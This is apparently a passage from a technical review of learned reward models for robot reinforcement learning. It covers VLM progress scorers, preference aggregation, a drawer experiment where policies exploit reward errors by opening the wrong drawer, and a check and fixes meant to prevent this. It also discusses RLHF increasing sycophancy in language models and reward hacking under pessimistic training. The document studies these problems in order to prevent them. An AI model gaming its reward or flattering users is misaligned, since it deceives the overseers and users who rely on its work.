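Training a reward model may be unnecessary if a general VLM can already recognise progress. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, give a VLM the video up to time $t$ and a statement that it shows a robot completing the instruction. They do not ask for a percentage, because smaller models handle numbers badly. Instead they read off the probability that the model's next word is "True":

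$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

For 150 successful videos, the average score was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks. These correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The method therefore distinguishes tasks well, but its output is not a calibrated probability of success, which would be close to 100% for successful videos with the correct instruction.

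On Chen and colleagues' own benchmark of real robot tasks, the correlation between score and time was 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.86 for Robometer. They also used the scores to improve behaviour cloning by giving more weight to demonstration steps where the score rose. Across six tasks with ten trials each, total completions rose from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60, counting partly completed trials as fractions.

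TOPReward did less well in tests by other groups. In Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues' test, it ranked attempts with a correlation of only 0.13, using a VLM of the same family and size. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that its final score picked out the most complete attempt at a task less often than chance. Chen and colleagues report that the prompt's format can strongly affect the scores, which may explain part of the disagreement.

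Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, fine-tuned three separate copies of a VLM. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one judges whether the task is complete, and one compares the current frame with an earlier frame and outputs +1 or −1. All the labels come from the timing of frames in videos from 24 sources. The team then improved a VLA with PPO in simulation, using one reward at a time, and put other groups' models through the same procedure:

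| Reward used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer-4B | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, comparison | 56.6% |
| Large Reward Models, completion | 57.0% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| Large Reward Models, sum of all three | 55.3% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Adding the three rewards gave a worse result than using any one of them. The comparison reward may be partly responsible. It gives +1 whenever the robot is even slightly closer to the goal than before, so a robot that creeps forward collects more reward than one that finishes quickly. The sum also mixes quantities with different ranges, and Wu, Yuan and colleagues did not claim that these quantities belong on one scale.

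The table is weaker evidence for ranking the models. Wu, Yuan and colleagues trained one policy per reward, so random variation between training runs could account for differences of two or three percentage points. Even the simulator's own reward improved the policy by only five points, which leaves little room for a good reward model to outperform a weaker one.

The differences were larger on real robots, where the team used progress scores to select rollouts for further behaviour cloning. When the robot had to open a drawer, using the fine-tuned model to select rollouts raised success from 28 to 37 of 60 trials, while using the same VLM without fine-tuning lowered it to 11. When the robot had to pull a tissue out of a box, the VLM without fine-tuning did slightly better, with 57 successes against 53. The fine-tuned model improved success on all four tasks in the study, while the VLM without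 fine-tuning improved it on two and reduced it on the other two.

### What these models miss

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a July 2026 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, points out that most models work from a few frames or short clips and miss small physical changes, such as a slipping grasp or the start of a bad contact. It recommends adding force and touch sensors. Robometer's developers also acknowledge that it has no access to contact forces and no output for safety. Such a model can therefore give the highest score to a policy that strains the motors, as could a person judging from video.

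Labelling frames by elapsed time also makes reward models weak at judging slow or uneven progress. A robot carefully aligning a part may look the same for several seconds, and the model has to distinguish this from being stuck. A robot can also lose progress it has made. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models and general-purpose VLMs on 1,117 videos of real robots, checking second by second whether each score moved in the right direction. Robometer-4B detected 87% of the moments when progress rose but only 26% of those when it fell, and only 18% of the falls it reported were real. GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing pairs of frames, detected 92% of the rises and 36% of the falls.

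Reversed videos may be a poor substitute for real setbacks. Liang, Lin and colleagues note that a dropped object looks nothing like a video played backwards. RoboReward-4B detected only 4% of the falls, but its developers designed it to grade complete rollouts, and it still selected successful ones well in the benchmark. A laboratory could therefore use it to sort recordings, even though it would be a poor reward for individual movements.

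The latest models trained on human labels of individual moments do better at finding failures. Nvidia's model, described by Leng and colleagues, labels every half second of a recording as normal, suboptimal or a failure. On 40 recordings of two-armed robots, it found 53% of the failure steps, while GPT-6 Astra found none. Nvidia's model also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. It uses later frames to judge earlier ones, so it suits recordings better than live training.

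Different steps of a long task can look alike. When a robot has to put several identical cups in a cupboard, picking up the first looks almost the same as picking up the second. Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that a reward model needs an explicit record of which steps are done, pending or undone. Without one, it may give the same score whether one cup remains or three.

The camera view given to a reward model may also show too little of the task to judge it fully. This was true of more than a third of the single camera views in Liang, Lin and colleagues' benchmark, and none of the models they tested had a way to report it. When the camera showed nothing of the task, most of the models that compared two frames still reported progress.

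A reward model's speed limits how often a robot can get a new score. Wu, Yuan and colleagues' progress model takes about 0.4 seconds per query, and their comparison model takes about seven seconds because it writes out its reasoning. They queried each model once every ten steps and reused the reward until the next query, so a movement could receive the reward for an earlier one.

### What people's comparisons add

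Human comparisons can capture qualities that success and progress labels leave out. In RoboArena, evaluators watched two policies attempt the same task, gave each a partial-success score, and said which they preferred. In 11% of cases, the preference did not match the scores. In one such case, both policies succeeded, but one moved sluggishly. In another, an evaluator preferred a policy with decisive movements to one that had succeeded by luck after several attempts.

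In the other 89% of cases, the preference agreed with the scores. A reward model trained on all these preferences would therefore learn mostly about success, with only a small part of its data showing how well the task was done beyond that. RoboReward used none of that evidence, because it took only the partial-success scores from RoboArena.

Comparing only successful rollouts makes it easier to judge how a robot performs a task separately from whether it succeeds. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) describes a method for producing robot demonstrations from videos of human hands. Ten people compared its results with demonstrations made by remote control, using only successful clips from 11 tasks and without knowing which method had produced each clip. They preferred the new method's clips in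 70% of comparisons, or 80% excluding ties. People can therefore tell successes apart, and they agree considerably. The study does not show which qualities shaped their preferences, because it asked them to consider how reasonable, stable, safe and repeatable the motion was, as well as its value as training data.

Asking people about one quality at a time would help with this. In Freeform Preference Learning, a method from Liang, Lin and colleagues, people name the qualities they care about and compare rollouts on each. The designer then has separate scores for, say, smoothness and caution, and can see when they conflict. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which collects human comparisons of policies in simulation, found that people chose more accurately when they had to justify their choices in writing.

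Comfort is harder to judge from video because a viewer can't feel the robot's touch. In a user study for *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot arm wiped people's arms and legs as in a bed bath. The participants spoke up when a contact was uncomfortable, then rated safety and comfort afterward. All eight had no visible mobility limitations and were playing patients, so they may tolerate pressure differently from people who would need such a robot.

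Some preferences concern an amount, such as how hard a robot should press while wiping a table. *TacStyle* (2026), which adjusts such behaviour through language, notes that comparisons are easy to give but that learning a preference from them can take many rounds. A choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information. Even if the person never makes a mistake, finding their favourite among 16 levels of pressure takes at least four comparisons, and finding their favourite combination of pressure, speed and distance, with 16 levels each, takes at least twelve. An instruction to press a little harder can be quicker if the robot has learned what "a little" means.

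### When people disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each rollout a single score, so it cannot represent people's different preferences. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) observes that most methods assume one underlying reward and treat disagreement as noise. Suppose six of ten people want a drawer opened fast and four want it opened gently. The best-fitting scores differ by 0.41, which reproduces the 60% preference for fast opening exactly. But a policy trained to maximize the score will open the drawer fast every time.

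A reward model can also fail to capture strong preferences when people disagree. Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a clear favourite among a fast, a smooth and a distant motion, but their rankings form a cycle. The scores that best fit their comparisons are equal, so the reward model treats all three motions as equally good, although none of the three people thinks they are.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning several reward functions, so that the share of functions scoring one option higher matches the share of people who prefer it. For the drawer, six of ten functions would score the fast motion higher and four the gentle one, and each function would be used to train a separate policy. The method, which is presented for AI systems in general, does not require records of who made which choice. Variational Preference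 Learning, an earlier method for embodied control, learns a hidden variable for each person's taste, but its training data must show which labels came from the same person. Either method could give Ana and Ben different robot policies, but a robot working for both of them can still open the drawer in only one way at a time.

Most tests of preference learning use simulated annotators, which always choose the rollout with the higher known reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used them for its main experiments, then tested its methods on real choices that a crowd had made about simulated control tasks. None of the methods fitted the real choices well. Selecting the most informative pairs of rollouts to ask about had often helped with simulated annotators, but here it worked no better than selecting pairs at random. The paper suggests that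 the crowd held several conflicting preferences, although it did not test this by separating the annotators.

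## How policies exploit learned rewards, and how to test a reward before training

A reward model's mistakes do little harm while it only scores recordings, but a policy trained on its scores produces more of whatever the model overrates. Sometimes this is obvious, as in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where the reward from a VLM rose during training although the policy never completed the task. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, exploitation of the reward model was easier to miss because the policy's success rate also rose.

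### More successes and more wrong drawers

In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. Here the instruction is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer starts partly open. A rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and fails to open the middle one. The cloned policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and made wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

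Luo and colleagues then trained this policy with PPO, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the only reward, given once at the end of each rollout. Over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Five runs with the simulator's completion score raised success with no clear change in wrong-object failures. These are the changes in percentage points, including results for two other rewards:

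| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures | All rollouts that open the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer, with its developers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Simulator's completion score | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The starting policy, the algorithm and the number of rollouts were the same in every row, so the reward caused the difference. The last column also includes successes in which the arm opened both drawers, which may be unwanted too.

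The developers' recipe rewards the policy for predicted progress, penalizes it for each step, and ends the rollout once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer rollouts, that probability exceeded 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had found the same error in RoboReward.

The behaviour carried over to hardware. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for the cloned policy and 120 for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the cloned policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion score. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so training on Robometer clearly led to more of these failures, though how many more is uncertain. Success also rose, to 17.5% with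 Robometer and 20.0% with the completion score.

To find the cause, the team changed the instruction and scored the same videos again. Robometer's scores fell to almost zero for "pick up the cup", so they do depend on the type of task. But for "open the top drawer", rollouts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle drawer higher for this instruction. Both models' scores reflect whether a drawer has opened, but not reliably whether it is the drawer in the instruction.

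### How training reweights rollouts

The KL penalty makes it possible to work out which behaviours a reward will make more common. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces the rollout $\tau$, and let $r(\tau)$ be the rollout's score. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Now define a reweighted version of the initial policy:

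$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r(\tau)/\beta}\big]$$

Solving this definition for $r(\tau)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. $\pi^*$ multiplies the probability of each rollout by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A small $\beta$ means a light penalty and strong optimization. At $1/\beta = 2$, if one rollout scores 0.5 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7.

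The cloned drawer policy's 512 evaluation rollouts make a convenient example. Their average Robometer score was 0.32. The successes averaged 0.64 and the wrong-object failures 0.61, which leaves an average of 0.18 for the other failures. At $1/\beta = 2$ the calculation is:

| Outcome | Rollouts | Initial share | Mean score | Factor $e^{2r}$ | Rollouts × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
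| Success | 88 | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 317 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 72 | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 244 | 23% |
| Other failure | 352 | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 505 | 47% |

After the real training runs, the shares were about 27%, 25% and 48%. The match is partly luck, because $1/\beta$ was chosen for illustration and the calculation assigns every rollout the mean score of its class.

For weak optimization, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the new share of an outcome $c$ is approximately

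$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's mean score and $\bar r$ is the mean over all rollouts. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of what it competes with. Wrong-object failures therefore don't need to outscore successes. They only need to outscore the many rollouts in which the arm achieves almost nothing, and at 0.61 against an average of 0.32 they do so easily.

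Luo and colleagues saw this exchange by comparing rollouts from the same starting conditions before and after training. In a second drawer study, with a different layout and starting policy, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

Under stronger optimization, the spread of scores matters as well as the mean. Suppose one outcome always scores 0.5 and another scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. At $1/\beta = 0.1$, both have an average factor of about 1.05. At $1/\beta = 2$, the factors are 2.7 and 4.2, so the second outcome grows much faster. A reward that looks harmless under weak optimization can therefore become harmful when optimization is strong.

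The team saw this in a restricted version of the drawer experiment, in which training was limited to selecting among 24 fixed random inputs to a frozen diffusion policy. In one run, training converged on the highest-scoring inputs. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts and successes fell from 12 to 4, so monitoring the success rate would have revealed the problem.

The formula describes an ideal learner that can adjust the probability of each rollout separately. A neural network cannot do this, and PPO does not apply this exact penalty. Luo and colleagues reweighted each of the 512 rollouts by its own score, choosing $\beta$ to match the rise in Robometer's score during training. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. Reweighting can only change how often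 the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also create new ones.

In the restricted experiments, where the formula fits better, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 26 settings.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same mathematics to language models to explain why they agree with users' false beliefs more often after training on human preferences. Under weak optimization, agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The paper also shows that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that agree with false beliefs before this training, so a model that almost never agrees with them changes little. For a robot, this is a reason to remove wrong-object failures from the cloned policy before RL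 begins.

### Why overall accuracy hides the flaw

A common test of a reward model is whether it scores successes above failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the cloned policy's rollouts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 for successes against all failures, but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures.

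The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, or 17%, and Robometer separated successes from the remaining 83% with an AUROC of 0.914:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.85$$

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76. The model looks accurate because it gives other failures low scores, but policy training replaces those failures with wrong-object ones.

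This seems to conflict with a result from RoboReward. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues took a VLM and checkpoints of the reward model they trained from it, and used each to train policies on three simulated tasks. A model's accuracy on held-out rollouts correlated strongly with the success of the resulting policy (r = 0.83). They concluded that testing a reward on recorded data is a good guide to how well it will work in training.

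Both results can be true because the studies examined different things. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues compared versions of a model that ranged from untrained to fully trained. Accuracy matters a great deal over that range, because a policy learns little from a reward that cannot recognise success. They measured only the policies' success rates, and by that measure Robometer's drawer training would have looked good, because it raised success by 10.2 points. Luo and colleagues looked at which failures a fairly accurate model overrates, and an average over all rollouts does not show this.

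Accuracy also becomes less informative when the candidate rewards are all reasonably good. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) trained policies on a real arm for three tasks, using Robometer and four adapted versions of it as rewards. Across the 15 combinations of reward and task, the policy's success rate had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the reward ranked recorded rollouts and 0.24 with how well it detected success, and neither was statistically significant. With so few combinations, a true correlation of 0.75 for ranking would also fit the data, so the study does not refute the earlier result. Tests on the recorded rollouts identified the one reward that made a policy much worse, but didn't reliably rank the others.

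There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on average error. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, argue that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the true return a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model scores 1,000 recorded rollouts, of which 500 are successes. It gives each success 0.99 instead of 1, gives 1 instead of 0 to two rollouts that open the wrong drawer, and scores the rest correctly. Its mean error is only

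$$\frac{500 \times 0.01 + 2 \times 1}{1000} = 0.007$$

But the policy that maximizes this reward opens the wrong drawer every time. If the best policy always succeeds, the regret is 1, the largest possible value. The mean error is low only because wrong-object failures are rare in the recordings, and they can become common once training begins.

In this example, a KL penalty with $1/\beta = 2$ keeps the share of wrong-object failures to about 0.4%, up from 0.2%, if the initial policy behaves as in the recordings. The drawer policy was in a worse position because it started with 14%.

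### A check before training

Since the reweighting formula needs only the initial policy's rollouts, designers can use it before they train anything. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation conditions.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

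The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels automatically, and a person can label the videos when the rollouts are on hardware. In the 120 trials of the cloned policy on the physical arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 while all trials averaged 0.10, so the check would have given a warning there too.

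The last step requires judging which rollouts compete. In the drawer task, training can turn almost any kind of failure into a wrong-object failure, so the comparison is with all rollouts. In the team's second task, the arm has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or nearly the same red. The initial policy mostly picks a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaces stacking the target, and these two outcomes compete directly.

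Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position. With the near-red decoy in that position, it scored stacks of the decoy 0.67 on average and stacks of the target 0.55. The check therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object failures, and they rose from 20% to 69%. When the team swapped the two cubes, the same bias favoured the target, and training eliminated the wrong-object failures and raised success to 88%.

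The check gave the right prediction in all nine studies:

| Task and reward | Mean score of wrong-object failures | Mean score of what they compete with | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's own recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
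| Drawer, second layout and policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Rise | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No rise | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in second position, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys in second position, Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
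| Stacking, decoy in second position, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No rise | 20% → 0% |

The increase from 14% to 16% is no larger than the increase under the simulator's completion score. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training, all except those in the first and fourth rows.

This is a good record, but it comes from one group and two tasks, and several rows reuse the same initial policy. The prediction also depends on which comparison is used. In two of the stacking studies, wrong-object failures scored above the average of all rollouts (0.52 against 0.34, and 0.45 against 0.30), so applying the drawer rule would have led to a wrong prediction of a rise. To choose the right comparison, the team had to know that the policy picks cubes by position. They could see this because swapping the cubes hardly changed which position it picked.

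The check predicts whether training will make a type of failure more or less common, but it gives little indication of how much. Wrong-object failures outscored the average by 0.29 under Robometer and by 0.07 under its developers' recipe, yet training raised their rate by about 11 points in both cases. This is probably because the training algorithm rescales rewards within each batch, so the absolute gap between scores matters less. The check also covers only failures that someone thought to label and that the initial policy already makes.

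### Removing the credit for the wrong object

A heavier KL penalty is not enough to fix a flagged reward, because it only slows the policy's exploitation of it. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the requested instruction. This made the ranking worse because Robometer gives successes a high score under either instruction.

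Another simple rule is to give no reward if any unnamed object moves more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, 85 of the cloned policy's 88 successes nudged another drawer at least that far. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512.

They solved this by re-rendering the video. After each rollout, the software restores the simulator's state for each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction does not name back to where it started, and renders the frames again for Robometer to score. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new video shows the arm in the same place but the drawer only as far open as it was at the start, so the rollout gets little reward. The method needs no labels and leaves Robometer unchanged.

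With this reward, drawer success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the completion score. On the physical arm, the resulting policies succeeded about as often as the ordinary Robometer policies but had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2%. In the stacking placement where Robometer had raised wrong-object failures to 69%, the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the improvement comes from the reset.

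Re-rendering needs a simulator, because the software must know and be able to change the position of every object. The finished policy can run on a real robot, but a team that trains directly on hardware cannot use the method in this form. The method would also work poorly for tasks that require moving unnamed objects, such as pushing a box aside to reach the drawer, because the edited video would show the box back in the way. It also removes only one kind of false credit. For example, a gripper that hides the requested object from the camera would still hide it in the edited video.

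### Ensembles and pessimism

Re-rendering requires knowing what the reward model gets wrong. A more general approach is to lower the reward wherever the model might be wrong. Designers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. They can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement as the reward.

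Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers all three. If $r$ varies over the plausible scores for one piece of behaviour, the cautious reward under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \approx \bar r - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta}$$

Suppose three models give a rollout scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.7. At $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives 0.61 and the variance approximation gives 0.62. The result approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks. A smaller $\beta$ also means stronger optimization, so the formula gives more conservative scores when a policy can exploit errors most.

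*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) extends the penalty to simulated disagreement among human evaluators. This distinguishes a model's lack of data from differences in what people want, although the penalty discourages the behaviour in both cases.

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members do not share it. The drawer results suggest this is a serious limitation, although Luo and colleagues did not test an ensemble. Averaging the scores of Robometer and RoboReward-8B gives 0.78 for wrong-object failures, 0.80 for successes and about 0.56 for all rollouts, so the check would still reject the reward. A penalty for disagreement might make things worse, because it would lower the reward for wrong-object failures less than for the idle failures they replace. The two models' mean scores differ by 0.34 on wrong-object failures but by 0.47 over all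 rollouts, partly because RoboReward's scores are generally high.

Penalizing disagreement between predictions of something other than reward has the same limitation. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains several models to predict what will happen next as a robot hand manipulates objects, and penalizes the policy for actions on which the predictions differ. This steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations. But predictions of motion can agree perfectly about how the upper drawer will slide open even if it is the wrong drawer.

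The best robot evidence for pessimism comes from *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't use an ensemble. *RARM* compares short clips of a rollout with clips from one successful demonstration and uses the best match to estimate how far the task has advanced. The policy receives a reward of 1 only if the match is good enough to trust and the estimated progress is higher than any it has reached before. If the match is weak, the progress estimate stays where it was and the reward is zero.

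Yang and colleagues used this reward to train a VLA on a real two-armed robot. After 90 training rollouts, the robot folded clothes successfully in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 9 after training on Robometer and 7 after training on a plain success signal. When it had to hand an object from one arm to the other, it succeeded 23 times with this reward, 5 times with Robometer and 14 times with the success signal, so Robometer's progress scores were less useful than the success signal on this task.

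It is unclear how much of this came from caution, because RARM also had a demonstration of each task, which Robometer did not, and Yang and colleagues did not report a real-robot run without the confidence threshold. In simulation, removing the threshold or making it too strict reduced success on both tasks they tested. They also compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding. The failed attempt collected half as much reward as the successful one with the threshold, and 1.9 times as much without it.

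Pessimism can also backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on recorded data, which kept them closer to a reference model, could show more reward hacking when they later trained on new outputs. The result may not carry over to robots, but robot policies often go through the same two stages. A team should therefore retest the reward on the policy that will enter the second stage, even if the first stage was conservative.

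### Retraining on discovered failures

If a reward model overrates a failure, a natural response is to add examples of that failure to its training data. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the right action on the wrong object, because the models fail to recognise them. RoboReward's invented instructions and Robometer's comparisons between tasks both train a model to use the instruction, but neither prevented the drawer error.

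Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model Robometer on about 11,000 robot failures and corrections, which raised its rank correlation with the true order of recorded attempts from 0.44 to 0.79. They did not train a policy with the fine-tuned model's rewards, so this result does not show whether fine-tuning made the model harder to exploit.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues adapted Robometer to five tabletop tasks, using failures from four sources: attempts in which an operator guided the arm by hand to fail, the initial policy's own mistakes, videos of a person acting out failures with bare hands, and failures generated by software in a simulated copy of the scene. They then trained a VLA on a real arm for three of the tasks, with a reward that combined Robometer's progress estimate with a person's judgement of success.

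Policies trained with the original Robometer succeeded in 40% of trials on average, compared with 60% to 73% for the adapted versions. Failures guided by hand gave the best result, but the sources that took less work came close. The largest problem was in cup stacking, where the original model gave a score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved any cup, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training with this reward reduced success from 45% to 5%. Each single-task result comes from 20 trials, so the ranking of the four sources is uncertain.

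More failure data did not always help. On a test set of 250 graded rollouts, ten of the initial policy's rollouts per task improved the reward model about as much as five hand-guided attempts, but twenty made it worse than it was without adaptation. Training also lasted longer with more data, so Thiruvenkadam and colleagues could not tell whether the extra examples or the extra training caused the decline.

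These failures were staged or came from the policy before RL, so the study doesn't show what happens when a team finds an exploit and trains the reward model on it. A control experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They trained a small classifier to recognise success on the drawer task, using 384 rollouts labelled by the simulator. Three quarters of the rollouts came from policies in earlier development runs, including some trained against a learned reward, so the data included the behaviour that such training produces.

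In the second drawer study, the classifier gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, below the average of 0.12. Training on its scores raised success by 15.8 points and did not increase wrong-object failures. Multiplying its scores by Robometer's raised success by almost the same amount (15.5 points), so Robometer added nothing measurable. A few hundred well-chosen labels were therefore more useful on this task than a general reward model trained on a million recordings. But the classifier works for only one task, and its labels came from a simulator.

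A repaired reward may also be reliable only for the policy that exposed its mistakes. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, found that in small test environments and simulated control tasks, a learned reward that worked for the policy trained alongside it could fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch. A new policy explores different behaviour and can reach situations that the reward model has never been corrected on. A team that reuses a repaired reward should therefore repeat the four-step check with rollouts from the new policy, which takes far less effort than discovering the next exploit through training.

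## Using demonstrations to guide and limit the policy

Demonstrations show the task done as the designers intended, so they contain information that a flawed reward may lack. Designers can use them in four ways during training, and often use one set of recordings in several of these ways.

| Job | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Observations and the demonstrator's actions | Fit a network that outputs the same actions | A policy that can already do part of the task | Small errors lead to situations that no demonstration covers |
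| Data for RL | The same recordings, with a reward for each step | Estimate how much reward each action leads to | A policy that can outperform the demonstrator | The policy still exploits errors in the reward |
| Source of reward | Recordings, sometimes without actions | Fit a score that favours the demonstrated behaviour | A reward function | Many scores fit the recordings, and some are wrong elsewhere |
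| Reference | The recordings or a policy cloned from them | Charge the policy for behaving differently | A policy that resembles the demonstrator | The policy keeps bad habits |

Behaviour cloning uses demonstrations to guide the policy, but its errors accumulate. If a cloned policy has a 1% chance at each decision of making a mistake it cannot recover from, it gets through the drawer task's 75 decisions only 47% of the time. More demonstrations do not always help. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Jianlan Luo, Charles Xu and colleagues (2024) cloned policies for flipping an object in a pan, which succeeded in 47% of trials with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

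### Mixing demonstrations into the training data

The same paper introduces HIL-SERL, a system that trains policies directly on real robot arms. An operator first steers the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier trained on these examples gives a reward of 1 when it detects success and 0 otherwise. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Each training batch draws equally from the human data and the robot's own experience.

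The algorithm learns a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For a recorded step that earned reward $r$ and led to situation $s'$, it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take next. A demonstration therefore provides evidence of where an action leads, and the policy does not have to copy it. If the demonstrator hesitated above a slot and the current policy has a quicker next move, the estimate uses the quicker move.

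The operator watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. These corrections are added to the human data, and the operator steps in less as the policy improves. Jianlan Luo and colleagues advise against long corrections that complete the task, because these inflate the value estimates early in training.

The HIL-SERL policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each of 12 tasks, including inserting computer memory and fitting a timing belt. Training took one to two and a half hours for most tasks and six hours for the timing belt. Policies trained by imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, although for most tasks they were trained on the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6, because discounting makes a reward for success worth more if it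 comes sooner.

On three tasks, the team compared several ways of using demonstrations. These are the success rates in percent:

| Use of demonstrations | Memory insertion | Car dashboard assembly | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL without demonstrations or corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 12 | 35 | 46 |
| Cloned policy plus a learned correction (residual RL) | 0 | 0 | 97 |
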